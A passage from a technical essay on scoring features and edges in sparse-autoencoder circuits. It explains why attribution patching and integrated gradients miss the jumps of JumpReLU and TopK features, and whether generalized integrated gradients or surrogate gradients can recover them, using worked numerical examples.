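Kharlapenko and colleagues reduce the work differently, by keeping only the features with the highest node scores in each layer as possible targets for edges. Their node score is gradient times activation, so an inactive feature scores zero. Features that an intervention would switch on are therefore unlikely to be kept.

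There is also less evidence for edge scores. Both teams compared node scores with real interventions, but Kharlapenko and colleagues note that neither carried out full ablations of edges. Kharlapenko and colleagues did test one kind of link directly. Some features in their model detect which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word, and others become active just before the model performs the task. Removing the directions of the first group clearly weakened the second for most tasks. Because this was a real intervention, the measured effect included any features in the second group that switched off. But they averaged only over activations that were non-zero to begin with, so features that switched on were not counted.

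### Which intervention each score approximates

A score can be judged only against the intervention whose effect it estimates, and interventions differ in how they treat the errors. For a node score, the researcher changes one feature, holds the other features and the error of the same SAE at their clean values, and lets the rest of the model run. Later SAEs don't affect the result, because their features and errors are recomputed and always add up to the activation that the model computes.

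To score the edge from u to d, the researcher computes the value d would take if u changed, and sets d to that value. The other nodes that u directly affects, including the error at d's layer, keep their clean values. Changing u from 2 to 0 therefore sets f to 0 and leaves the error at 0, so x becomes 0 and m falls by 2.8. That is more than twice the total effect of u, which is −1.2. In an ordinary run with u set to 0, the error rises to 0.8 and offsets most of the drop, but that contribution belongs to the edge from u to the error.

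A researcher can also freeze the errors in all later layers and let only the features respond. Each later activation is then the reconstruction from the new feature values plus the old error, so the jumps affect the forward pass. The matching gradient has a stop-gradient on the error and no pass-through. Leaving out the pass-through gradient is correct if the errors are meant to stay fixed, but a mistake if the researcher wants the effect in the original model.

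| Intervention | Exact effect, u from 2 to 0 | Estimate | Exact effect, u from 0 to 2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change u, let the later error follow | −1.2 | −1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Change u, freeze the later error | −2.8 | −1.2 | +2.8 | 0 |
| Set f to its value on the other input | −2.8 | −2.8 | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Change f only through u (edge score) | −2.8 | −1.2 | +2.8 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows agree only because the example has a single downstream feature. In a real circuit, an edge score covers one route from u to the output, while the effect with frozen errors covers every route through later features.

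Freezing an error can also push the model into unusual states. If f is 1.4 while the error stays at 0.8, x becomes 2.2, although x is only 0.8 or 1.4 on the two actual inputs. The estimates are exact here because m is a straight line, but a real model may respond to such a value in ways it never does on ordinary text.

### Three kinds of zero

A score of exactly zero can mean that a feature has no effect, that the code contains a mistake, or that the method cannot detect the effect. A researcher can usually tell which by looking at the factors separately.

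If the gradient is zero for every SAE feature, including the active ones, but the model's gradient at the same layer is not, the error term is probably missing a stop-gradient. The features' true effects may be of any size. Adding the stop-gradient restores the feature gradients.

An attribution score of zero for an inactive feature is correct when the intervention sets the feature to zero. The gradient is usually non-zero, but the feature's activation doesn't change, so a real ablation would have no effect either. Ablating features where they are inactive can still spoil an experiment. Elimadi tested GPT-2 Small on sentences that name two people, where the model has to work out which one receives something. In an early version, Elimadi ablated the 100 highest-scoring features only at the last token, where the model gives its answer. Of these, 98 were never active there, because they act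 mostly at the name tokens. Once Elimadi ablated each feature at the task's key tokens where it was active, all 100 could be tested.

One zero gradient in the same study had nothing to do with SAEs. Elimadi measured each feature's effect on the model's predictions as a whole with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence is therefore at its minimum on the clean run, where its gradient is zero, so attribution patching would give every feature a score of zero. Elimadi ran real ablations instead.

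Switching makes the score of an edge to an inactive downstream feature zero, because σ′ is zero there, even if the output's gradient with respect to that feature and the change in the upstream feature are both large. This zero is correct if the downstream feature stays inactive after the intervention, as most inactive features do, and wrong if it switches on. The score is zero whether the feature is just below its threshold or far below it. In some graphs, edges point to pre-activations instead, which avoids the factor σ′.

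## Does averaging gradients along a path recover the jump?

Attribution patching gives a score of zero to an edge into an inactive feature because it uses the slope at only one point, the clean run. Averaging the slope at many points between the clean and patched values corrects for curvature and includes the slope on the far side of a threshold. However, it leaves out the jump at the threshold, no matter how many points it uses.

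### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced this method, integrated gradients, in 2017 to score the inputs of a neural network, such as the pixels of an image. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, later put its mathematics on a firmer footing. Let F be the network's output, x the input to explain and x′ a baseline, such as a black image. The method moves from x′ to x in a straight line and gives input i the score

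IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The integral is the average slope with respect to input i along the line. Attribution patching has the same form but uses the slope at one end of the line instead of the average.

Averaging corrects the error in the earlier curvature example, where m varies as −0.25 f² and f goes from 1.2 to 0. The slope is −0.6 at the start, 0 at the end and −0.3 on average. The score is therefore −0.3 × (−1.2) = +0.36, which is the true effect, whereas the single gradient gave +0.72.

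When several inputs change together, their scores add up to the total change in the output, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Lerma and Lucas illustrate it with F = x₁x₂, which rises from 0 to 1 as the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Along the straight line, both slopes rise evenly from 0 to 1, so each input scores 0.5. Using only the gradients at the start would give each input 0, and using only those at the end would give each 1. A curved path would give the two inputs unequal scores, but they would still add up to 1.

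This kind of score is an input's share of a joint change, which can differ from the input's own indirect effect. For example, changing x₁ alone from 0 to 1 has no effect while x₂ stays at 0, yet x₁ scores 0.5. The share equals the indirect effect when only one input changes.

### Why completeness requires continuity

Let g(t) be the output a fraction t of the way along the line. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum of the output's slopes with respect to each input, each multiplied by that input's total change. The scores therefore add up to the integral of g′(t) from 0 to 1, and completeness holds if this integral equals g(1) − g(0). The gradient theorem, which extends the fundamental theorem of calculus to paths through several dimensions, guarantees this for well-behaved functions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) uses it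 to derive completeness for curved paths as well as straight ones.

In its usual form, the theorem requires a continuous derivative, which ReLU networks lack, so Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the function is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that the theorem is false under these conditions. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a function that climbs from 0 to 1 over the unit interval without jumping. It equals 1/2 on the middle third of the interval, 1/4 and 3/4 on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on. The flat stretches have a total length of 1, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and averages to zero, even though the function rises by 1.

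Lerma and Lucas prove the theorem under two stronger conditions. First, the function must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for some constant K, the output never changes by more than K times the distance moved. Second, it must be differentiable at almost every point of the path. The second condition does not follow from the first. For example, max(x, y) is Lipschitz continuous and differentiable almost everywhere in the plane, but it is not differentiable anywhere on the line x = y, so a path along that line has no gradients to average.

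ReLU meets the first condition with K = 1. JumpReLU fails it for every K, because its average slope across the threshold has no upper limit. TopK fails it in the same way when one feature replaces another in the top k. Lundstrom and colleagues study networks that combine maximum functions, which include ReLU, with very smooth functions such as tanh. Any such combination is continuous, so this class also excludes JumpReLU and TopK.

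For a function that is smooth apart from some jumps, the correct equation is

total change = integral of the slope + sum of the jumps

Integrated gradients gives only the first term. It can still get the total right if the jumps cancel. For example, the TopK feature P, which switched off and back on at an activation of 1.0, gets a score of zero, which is correct because its activation is the same at both ends of the path.

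### The running example

In the running example, the upstream feature u falls from 2 to 0, and the downstream feature switches off at u = 2/3. Its slope with respect to u is 0.3 until then and 0 afterwards. The downstream feature is on for two thirds of the path, so the average slope is 0.2 and the score is 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4.

The true change is −1.4, so averaging misses −1.0, which is the jump. Averaging does worse here than the single gradient, which gave −0.6. The single gradient wrongly extends the slope of 0.3 beyond the threshold, which happens to make up for part of the missing jump.

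| Change in u | True change in f | Single gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 0 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| From 0 to 2 | +1.4 | 0 | +0.4 |

In the other direction averaging does better, because most of the path lies above the threshold even though the clean run does not.

In general, when a JumpReLU feature switches, integrated gradients is wrong by exactly the threshold θ, whether the feature switches on or off and however far the pre-activation moves. If the pre-activation changes linearly and ends at z₁, the single gradient is wrong by |z₁|. The single gradient is more accurate for a feature that switches off whenever z₁ is between −θ and θ. When a feature switches on, z₁ is above θ, so integrated gradients is always more accurate.

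Averaging can therefore keep some edges that attribution patching would discard. With an output measure of m = 2x, as before, the edge from u to f scores +0.8 instead of 0 when u rises from 0 to 2. The true effect, with the error frozen, is +2.8. But a feature that barely crosses its threshold still scores close to zero. If its pre-activation ends at 1.01, the averaged gradient predicts an activation of 0.01, while the true activation is 1.01.

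The TopK example with k = 1 gives a similar result. P's pre-activation fell from 1.4 to 1.2, while Q's stayed at 1.3. P's activation has a slope of 1 until its pre-activation falls to 1.3 and a slope of 0 after that, so the averaged gradient predicts an activation of 1.3 for P and 0 for Q. The true values are 0 for P and 1.3 for Q. The error, measured as a distance, is 96% of the true change, slightly worse than the single gradient's 93%.

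Choosing another path would not solve the problem. For JumpReLU, averaging along any path from an active to an inactive state misses the same amount, θ. For TopK, the amount missed depends on the path, because the jump equals the pre-activation at which one feature replaces another in the top k. Suppose feature P's pre-activation falls from 1.4 to 0.3 while feature Q's rises from 0.4 to 1.5, so that Q replaces P. P's activation then falls from 1.4 to 0, a change of −1.4. If both pre-activations move together, they meet at 0.9, and averaging captures −0.5 of that change. If P moves first, they meet at 0.4 and averaging captures −1.0. If Q moves first, they meet at 1.4 and averaging captures none of the change.

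### Would more steps help?

In practice, software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points. The exact integral would also miss the jump, so this approximation is not the cause. In the paper on Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues warned that the discontinuity in their encoder causes problems for methods such as integrated gradients, which they described as approximating a path integral in discrete steps. They gave Marks and colleagues' use of the method on SAEs as an example.

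Sam Marks, the first author of that work, questioned the warning in a comment on Rajamanoharan and colleagues' April 2024 AI Alignment Forum post announcing the paper. Marks thought that integrated gradients handles a discontinuity well as long as some of the points lie close to it on both sides. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Gated SAE paper, disagreed, though without having fully worked through the maths. Nanda argued that the discontinuity is "invisible to IG because it only takes derivatives", so the method treats ReLU and JumpReLU identically. Marks accepted this.

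The running example confirms Nanda's argument. If we replace the JumpReLU with an ordinary ReLU shifted by the threshold, ReLU(z − 1), the new activation falls from 0.4 to 0 as u falls from 2 to 0, and the averaged gradient gives the exact change, −0.4. The two functions have the same derivative everywhere except at z = 1, where neither has one. Any method that uses only derivatives must therefore give both the same score, although the true change is −0.4 for the shifted ReLU and −1.4 for the JumpReLU.

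With more steps, the estimate converges to the wrong value. It is −0.36 with 10 equally spaced points from u = 0 to u = 1.8, −0.396 with 100 points, and −0.3996 with 1,000. Points very close to the threshold don't help, because the slope of f with respect to u is 0.3 just above the threshold and 0 just below it, and neither slope depends on the height of the jump.

Marks's suggestion would work for a method that compared activations instead of slopes. The activation is about 1 on one side of the threshold and 0 on the other, so the sum of the changes between neighbouring points would include the jump. But that sum equals the activation at the end minus the activation at the start, so computing it requires no intermediate points.

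### What the accuracy check measured

Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients with 10 steps for the node scores in their main experiments. According to Lundstrom and colleagues, the method's inventors recommend 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Ten steps can still remove most of the error from curvature. In the example with m = −0.25 f², using the points in Marks and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of +0.324, which is 10% below the true effect of +0.36. The estimate from a single gradient was 100% above it.

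Averaging gradients along a path takes more computation than attribution patching. Nodes that do not depend on each other, such as the features of one SAE, can share a calculation, but nodes in successive parts of the model cannot. In each layer of Pythia-70M, attention and the MLP run in parallel. The SAEs therefore form 13 successive stages, one for the embeddings and two for each of the six layers. At 10 steps per stage, this requires 130 gradient calculations for each pair of inputs, compared with one for attribution patching. Marks and colleagues considered this manageable because their models were small.

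To check the accuracy of both methods, they took 30 inputs such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". They measured the exact indirect effect of SAE features and errors at individual token positions and plotted the two estimates against it. The single gradient's underestimates were most notable in the first-layer MLP and the early residual stream. Averaging improved the estimates significantly.

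This is good evidence that averaging corrects for curvature, but it doesn't show whether averaging recovers jumps, since these SAEs used ReLU, which has no jump. In a pair of ReLU SAEs that Marks had released, Li found that features crossing zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change in downstream activations after an intervention that made some feature cross.

Even with JumpReLU SAEs, the check would not have tested jumps, because it covered only node scores, which do not pass through an encoder. In the running example, integrated gradients would move f directly from 1.4 to 0, passing through values such as 0.5 that an encoder with a threshold of 1 never produces. The output measure is still continuous over this range, so completeness holds and the score is the correct −2.8.

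So averaging is a sound way to improve node scores for any type of SAE. Nanda's objection applies to edge scores, where Marks and colleagues' formula uses only the slopes at the clean run.

### Adding the jumps back

If integrated gradients leaves out the jumps, one can calculate them separately and add them. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) developed such a method in *Generalized Integrated Gradients* at ZestFinance, a loan underwriting company. Lenders in the United States have to explain individual decisions, and their scoring models may combine neural networks with decision trees. A tree's output changes only when an input passes a cutoff, such as a certain income. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and integrated gradients would give every input a score of zero even if the applicant's result had changed completely.

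Generalized Integrated Gradients first finds all the points where the path crosses a cutoff. It integrates the gradient over the stretches between them, as before, and then adds the jump at each crossing. A JumpReLU feature divides neatly into the two parts:

JumpReLU(z) = ReLU(z − θ) + θ · H(z − θ)

where H is again the step function. In the running example, the first part contributes −0.4 and the second −1.0, which gives the correct total of −1.4.

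Merrill and colleagues measure a jump by evaluating the model twice at the crossing point, once with the trees' outputs fixed at their values just before the crossing and once with their values just after. For an SAE, the equivalent is to fix the set of active features. At z = 1, the activation is 1 if the feature is treated as active and 0 if it isn't, so the jump is 1.

Dividing a jump among several inputs is harder. One could replace the jump with a steep ramp, apply integrated gradients and then make the ramp steeper and steeper. But different ramps lead to different divisions. Merrill and colleagues therefore choose a division by means of axioms. The first four are standard requirements for attribution:

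- The scores add up to the total change.
- The scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores.
- An input that never affects the output scores zero.
- Inputs with interchangeable roles get equal scores.

They add four more requirements. The first strengthens the rule about interchangeable inputs, and the second makes the scores depend only on how the function behaves near the path. The third gives a score of zero to any input that does not change, and the fourth requires the scores to change sign when the path runs backwards. Attribution patching violates the fourth in the running example, where it gives −0.6 in one direction and 0 in the other.

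Merrill and colleagues prove that only their method satisfies all eight axioms for the functions they consider. If the path crosses a single cutoff, the input with that cutoff gets the whole jump. If it crosses several at once, the method divides the jump among those inputs using the weights of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. For example, a function might be 1 if two inputs are both positive and 0 otherwise. On a straight path from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), both inputs cross zero together, so each gets half of the jump.

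They also tested the method on decision-tree models with an added input. This input got no credit when it was pure noise and all the credit when it was a copy of the correct answer.

The proof covers continuous functions, functions with cutoffs on individual inputs, and continuous combinations of the two. A rule such as "income above 50,000" qualifies, but "income plus savings above 50,000" does not, because its boundary is at an angle to both axes. If the inputs are an SAE's pre-activations, JumpReLU qualifies because each feature has its own threshold. TopK does not, because it switches between P and Q where their pre-activations are equal, and that boundary is also at an angle to both axes.

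JumpReLU generally doesn't qualify either when the inputs are upstream features, because a downstream pre-activation usually depends on many of them. Suppose that z = 0.6 + 0.3u₁ + 0.1u₂, and that u₁ and u₂ both fall from 2 to 0. The pre-activation falls from 1.4 to 0.6, and the feature switches off halfway. The ordinary averaged gradients are −0.3 for u₁ and −0.1 for u₂, which leaves a jump of −1.0 to divide. It seems natural to divide it in proportion to how far each upstream feature moved the pre-activation, which gives u₁ three quarters and u₂ one quarter. The total scores are then −1.05 and −0.35, which add up to −1.4, but Merrill and colleagues' theorem does not show that this is the only acceptable division.

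Finding the crossings would also take more work than in a decision tree. A tree lists its cutoffs, so it is easy to calculate where a straight path meets them. In a language model, the layers between two SAEs bend the path, so a researcher would have to run those layers at many points to narrow down where each feature switches. With JumpReLU, this search is unnecessary if only the total jump matters. Every jump has height θ and repeated crossings cancel, so it is enough to know whether the feature is active at each end. Under TopK, the height depends on where along the path one feature replaces another.

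Integrating along a path is not worthwhile for scoring a single edge. Only one upstream feature, u, changes, so completeness requires its score to equal the downstream feature's whole change, which is −1.4 in the running example. Running the intervening layers once with u set to 0 gives the same number directly. Generalized Integrated Gradients helps only when several upstream features change together and a researcher wants to divide the credit among them.

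Other approaches keep the averaging but handle the jump differently. Li averages the gradients of the pre-activations, which do not jump, and then reselects the active features. One could also replace the encoder's derivative near the threshold with an artificial one large enough to stand in for the jump, as some SAE training methods do.

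## Can the surrogate gradients used in training be used for attribution?

The missing jump is also a problem when training a JumpReLU SAE, because gradient descent cannot adjust a threshold whose derivative is zero. The usual solution is to keep the jump in the forward pass but use a made-up derivative, called a surrogate gradient, near the threshold in the backward pass. The standard surrogate doesn't help with attribution because it never enters the calculation. A version that does enter is accurate on average but can be far off for the input a researcher wants to explain.

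### Straight-through estimators

The most common surrogate is the straight-through estimator (STE). Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named it in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted to save computation with gates that turn parts of a network on or off. A gate with input a outputs 1 with probability sigm(a) and 0 otherwise, where sigm is a smooth curve rising from 0 to 1.

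Let L(1) be the loss with the gate on and L(0) the loss with it off. To train the gate, one needs to know how the expected loss changes with a:

sigm(a) × (1 − sigm(a)) × (L(1) − L(0))

The last factor is the difference between two complete runs, so measuring it directly for every gate would take an extra run per gate. Researchers use attribution patching to avoid having to do so many runs.

The STE avoids these runs by treating the gate in the backward pass as if its output equalled its input. Whatever gradient arrives at the output goes to the input unchanged. For a simple step function H(a), programmers can write this with a stop-gradient, sg:

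a + sg(H(a) − a)

In the forward pass the two a's cancel and leave H(a). In the backward pass the bracket counts as a constant, so the derivative is 1.

This estimate is biased because it replaces the difference L(1) − L(0) with a slope. Bengio and colleagues note that it has the right sign for a single layer of gates. This holds if the loss only rises or only falls as the gate's output goes from 0 to 1. Through several layers, even the sign may be wrong.

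The STE still trained networks well. In a test on handwritten digits, a network with 2,000 gates had an error rate of 1.39% with the STE, compared with 1.60% with ordinary ReLU gates. An unbiased estimator did worse, at 1.89%, and needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the gates. A gradient can therefore be good for training without accurately estimating an effect.

### Training a threshold

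Rajamanoharan and colleagues adapted the idea to JumpReLU. Their loss for an input x is

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ is the price of each active feature. The threshold θ appears only inside step functions, so they give the backward pass two pseudo-derivatives:

for the activation, JumpReLU(z): −(θ/ε) × K((z − θ)/ε)

for the count of active features, H(z − θ): −(1/ε) × K((z − θ)/ε)

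K is a kernel, a function that picks out values near zero. They use a rectangle, equal to 1 between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere, so a threshold gets a gradient only from inputs whose pre-activation lies within ε/2 of it. They set the window width ε to 0.001, after scaling the model's activations to a mean squared length of 1. Other kernels, such as a triangle or a bell curve, gave similar results.

These formulas follow from the fact that the average loss over many inputs has a useful gradient even though the loss on each input does not. Take an SAE with one feature whose pre-activation equals the input x, and let λ be 0.25. If x is 1.4, the loss is 0.25 for every threshold below 1.4, because the feature is active and reconstructs x perfectly. For every higher threshold, the feature is off and the loss is 1.4², or 1.96. Both stretches are flat. But if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2,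 the average loss is a smooth curve:

E[L] = θ³/6 + 0.125 × (2 − θ)

The first term comes from inputs below the threshold, which the SAE fails to reconstruct, and the second from inputs above it, which each add 0.25. The curve is lowest at θ = 0.5. At θ = 1 its slope is 0.375, so training should lower the threshold.

In general, Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that

∂E[L]/∂θ = (E[I | z = θ] − λ) × p(θ), with I = 2θ v · (x − x̂)

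where v is the feature's decoder direction and p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. A small increase in θ switches the feature off only on inputs just above the threshold. The density measures how common those inputs are, and the bracket is the increase in squared error on such an input minus the saving of λ. In the example, the error rises by 1 and the density is ½, which gives (1 − 0.25) × ½ = 0.375.

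A batch of training data will contain practically no inputs exactly at the threshold, so the method uses nearby ones. Counting the samples in a small window and dividing by its width is a standard way to estimate a density, called kernel density estimation. With the two pseudo-derivatives, the average gradient over a batch of N inputs is

(1/(Nε)) × Σ (I(x) − λ) × K((z − θ)/ε)

which is a kernel density estimate of the true gradient.

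The contributions of single inputs differ greatly from their average. With a threshold of 1 and a window of 0.1, 95% of the inputs in the example contribute nothing. Those just above the threshold contribute −2.5 each, and those just below contribute about +17. The average is 0.36, close to the correct 0.375, but the true derivative for each of these inputs is zero.

A narrower window reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier. In a batch of 4,096, the size Rajamanoharan and colleagues used, about 200 of the example's inputs would fall in a window of 0.1 and only two in a window of 0.001. Training can tolerate this noise because it averages over many batches. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion tokens, or about two million batches.

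### Which parameters receive the surrogate?

In this recipe, only the threshold gets a surrogate gradient. The pre-activation, x, keeps its ordinary derivative, and a comment in the published code reads "We don't apply STE to x input". The penalty on active features sends no gradient to the encoder's weights, so only the reconstruction loss trains them.

Attribution doesn't differentiate with respect to the thresholds, so backpropagating through a trained JumpReLU SAE still gives zero for every inactive feature. The surrogate helped set the thresholds during training, but it isn't part of the function the trained SAE computes.

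Later work has largely kept this approach. He et al. used the same estimator and width (0.001) for their Qwen3 SAEs, as did O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) in *Resurrecting the Salmon* for SAEs trained on medical text. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) also uses an STE for learned thresholds, including in a variant that keeps both strongly positive and strongly negative pre-activations.

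Anthropic's recipe uses the ordinary derivative with respect to the pre-activation, 1 or 0, although Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, write that they let the gradient flow through the STE to all parameters of the SAE. The gradient's wider reach may come from their sparsity penalty, which uses a smooth function of each activation instead of counting active features, so its gradient reaches the encoder through every active feature. They also add a small penalty for inactive features to keep them from falling out of use.

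Anthropic also uses a much wider window. It sets ε to 2, on activations scaled to an average length of √n for a vector of n numbers. For a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, that is about 4% of a typical activation's length, compared with 0.1% in the original recipe. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that SAEs are far easier to train with Anthropic's method. With the original recipe, changing the sparsity penalty had seemed to have no effect until after about a billion tokens. The post doesn't separate the effect of the wider window from that of the other changes. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the paper the post grew out of, used Anthropic's procedure for its JumpReLU SAEs.

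None of this changes the attribution formula as long as the pre-activation keeps its ordinary derivative. But the backward pass is defined in a library's code, not in the trained weights, so two libraries could give different edge scores for the same SAE if only one added a surrogate to its backward pass. It is worth checking the code before comparing scores.

### TopK training and dead features

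TopK SAEs have no threshold to learn, so they need no surrogate gradient. The k selected features get the ordinary gradient and the others get none. Gao and colleagues saved computation by calculating gradients only for the selected features.

The drawback is that a feature outside the top k cannot improve. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes how features that are no longer selected stop receiving gradient and "die". Bengio and colleagues had raised a similar concern about units that are nearly always off, and suggested adjusting each unit's bias until it was active often enough.

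Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died. They reduced this in two ways. First, each feature's encoder weights start out parallel to its decoder direction. Second, an auxiliary loss gives dead features something to learn from:

1. Compute the error of the normal reconstruction, e = x − x̂.
2. Select the dead features with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them.
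3. Use these features to produce a reconstruction of the error, ê.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the loss with a small weight, typically 1/32.

This adds about 10% to the cost of training. In their largest SAE, with 16 million features, only 7% were dead.

The auxiliary loss sends a gradient to inactive features, but this gradient comes from a separate calculation in which those features are on. It shows how a dead feature should change to explain more of the error. An edge score would have to reflect whether an intervention in an earlier layer would bring the feature into the top k, and this gradient doesn't measure that.

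*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) points out that even this gradient is zero for many inactive features if the auxiliary calculation uses a ReLU, because their pre-activations are negative. The paper instead uses a function with a small slope below zero and the usual slope above it.

Gao and colleagues also used attribution on a TopK SAE for GPT-2. They found a profanity feature among those with the highest gradient times activation, and setting that feature to negative values made the model swear much less. Gradient times activation is a node score, so they didn't need a surrogate gradient to compute it.

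### Moving the surrogate to the pre-activation

For edge scores, the surrogate would have to go into the derivative with respect to the pre-activation, because the gradient passes through there on its way to earlier features. For JumpReLU this gives

σ′(z) = H(z − θ) + (θ/ε) × K((z − θ)/ε)

The second term is a block of width ε and height θ/ε. Its area is θ, the height of the jump, so it stands in for the delta in the generalised derivative. The calculations below illustrate this idea and are not published results.

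A surrogate gradient does little to improve attribution patching, because a feature's pre-activation on the clean run rarely falls inside the window around the threshold. A steep ramp would fail to help for the same reason.

A path average is more likely to work. In the running example, where u falls from 2 to 0, the average over 10 steps gave −0.36 instead of the true −1.4. At those 10 points, the pre-activation goes from 0.80 to 1.34 in steps of 0.06.

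A surrogate with a width of 0.12 has a window from 0.94 to 1.06, which contains two of the points, 0.98 and 1.04. At each of them, the surrogate adds 0.3/0.12 = 2.5 to the slope with respect to u. This adds 0.5 to the average slope over the 10 points. Multiplying that by the change in u, −2, gives −1.0, which is the whole missing jump. The total is now −1.36, and the remaining error of 0.04 comes from using only 10 steps.

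Other widths give quite different results:

| Width of the window | Points inside | Added by the surrogate | Total estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | – | 0 | −0.36 |
| 0.12 | 2 | −1.0 | −1.36 |
| 0.09 | 2 | −1.33 | −1.69 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | −0.36 |
| 0.001, if a point happened to fall inside | 1 | −60 | about −60 |

With a width of 0.001, none of the points fall inside the surrogate's window, so it changes nothing. If the points were shifted slightly and one fell inside, the surrogate would add 0.3/0.001 = 300 to the slope there and −60 to the score.

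The chance of such a hit is 0.001/0.06, or 1 in 60, so on average the surrogate adds −60 × 1/60 = −1.0, which is exactly the right amount. This is why it works in training. But an attribution for one input gets either no correction or one that is 60 times too large. Averaging scores over many pairs of inputs cancels some of this error, but it would take about 6,000 pairs in which the feature switches to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the jump. With a single pair, it would take about 600 steps to be sure of a hit.

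A wider window avoids this problem, but no single width suits every feature. The width of 0.12 worked because it was exactly two steps. If another feature's pre-activation fell by 3.0 over the same 10 steps, each step would be 0.3. A point would then land in the window only 40% of the time and add −2.5 when it did. Adjusting the width to each feature's step size requires knowing how far each pre-activation moves. With that information, one can check directly whether a JumpReLU feature switches and add or subtract its threshold.

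Wide windows also cause errors near the threshold. Suppose the pre-activation falls from 1.4 to 1.03, so the feature stays on. The path still covers a quarter of the window, so with many steps the score includes a quarter of a jump that never happened. If the pre-activation falls to 0.97 instead, the feature switches off, but the score includes only three quarters of the jump. In effect, the surrogate gives the correct gradient of a different function, one whose activation rises linearly between 0.94 and 1.06 instead of jumping.

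One could also smooth the function explicitly. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) averages the network's output over small random changes to the input in order to extend a theorem to networks with ReLU. Shrinking these changes brings the smoothed function as close to the original as one likes for ReLU, but the smoothed activation of a JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 stays near 0.5 at the threshold, however small the changes are.

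The surrogate is more attractive when several upstream features change together. In the earlier example with u₁ and u₂, a surrogate with enough steps divides the jump in proportion to how far each feature moved the pre-activation, adding −0.75 to u₁'s score and −0.25 to u₂'s. It divides the jump automatically among any number of upstream features, with one backward pass per step.

### Surrogates in a chain

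A surrogate can work only if the pre-activation passes gradually through the window, which may not happen in a chain of SAEs. Suppose a second downstream feature, g, has a pre-activation of 0.4 + 0.8f and a threshold of 1, and the errors are frozen, so u affects g only through f. As u falls from 2 to 0, f drops from 1.4 to 1 and then jumps to 0. The pre-activation of g therefore drops from 1.52 to 1.2 and then jumps to 0.4, without entering a window around 1.

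The true change in g is −1.52, but with 10 steps and a width of 0.12 for both surrogates, the estimate is −0.69. The surrogate for g contributes nothing because g's pre-activation never falls inside its window, and using more steps wouldn't change that. The surrogate for f contributes at only one of the two points inside its window, because g is already off at the other. If the errors are instead recomputed from the model's activations at each step, later pre-activations change continuously and this particular problem disappears.

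For TopK, the surrogate would also have to include a gradient from each feature's pre-activation to the activation of every feature it might trade places with. In the earlier example, Q switched on when P fell below it, although Q's own pre-activation had not changed. Any derivative with respect to Q's pre-activation, however large, would be multiplied by that change of zero, so the surrogate would need a gradient from P's pre-activation to Q's activation.

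### Why the pass-through gradient is different

The pass-through gradient in Marks and colleagues' feature circuits resembles an STE, since both replace a derivative in the backward pass and send the incoming gradient on unchanged. An STE does this for a step function, which has a different derivative, so the result is not the true gradient. The pass-through gradient is exact because the SAE's output plus its error equals its input. But it bypasses the encoder, so it doesn't help with an edge that ends at one of the SAE's features.

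### Has anyone tested surrogates for attribution?

No published study appears to use a surrogate gradient for an SAE's selection rule and compare the resulting attributions with real interventions. Two related methods give some idea of what to expect.

The first is relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that RelP uses the same formula as attribution patching but changes the rules of the backward pass. For example, it treats attention patterns as constants and halves the gradient through products. If a network multiplies 2 by 3, gradient times input gives each factor a score of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradient gives each factor a score of 3, so the scores add up to the actual product, 6. A modified gradient can therefore make sense for attribution, but the halving rule is justified for each input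 separately, while the STE is justified only on average.

The second comes from image classifiers built from spiking neurons, which output 1 when an internal value exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals*, used surrogate gradients to make heatmaps meant to show which image regions mattered for a classification. The heatmaps were blurred and failed to single out the relevant regions. Kim and Panda attributed this to errors that build up as the gradient passes through successive surrogates, and they proposed a method that uses no gradients.

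This is only weak evidence about SAEs. Kim and Panda measured blur by how much the values in a heatmap varied, but a sharper map is not necessarily more accurate. Their surrogate was also too small to match the size of a jump. It was a triangle with a peak of 0.3, which they chose to keep gradients from exploding during training. With a threshold of 1, the triangle's area is 0.3, while a spike is a jump of 1, so even a perfect path average would have recovered less than a third of each jump.

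## How much does a graph of active features miss, and does choosing the active features again repair it?

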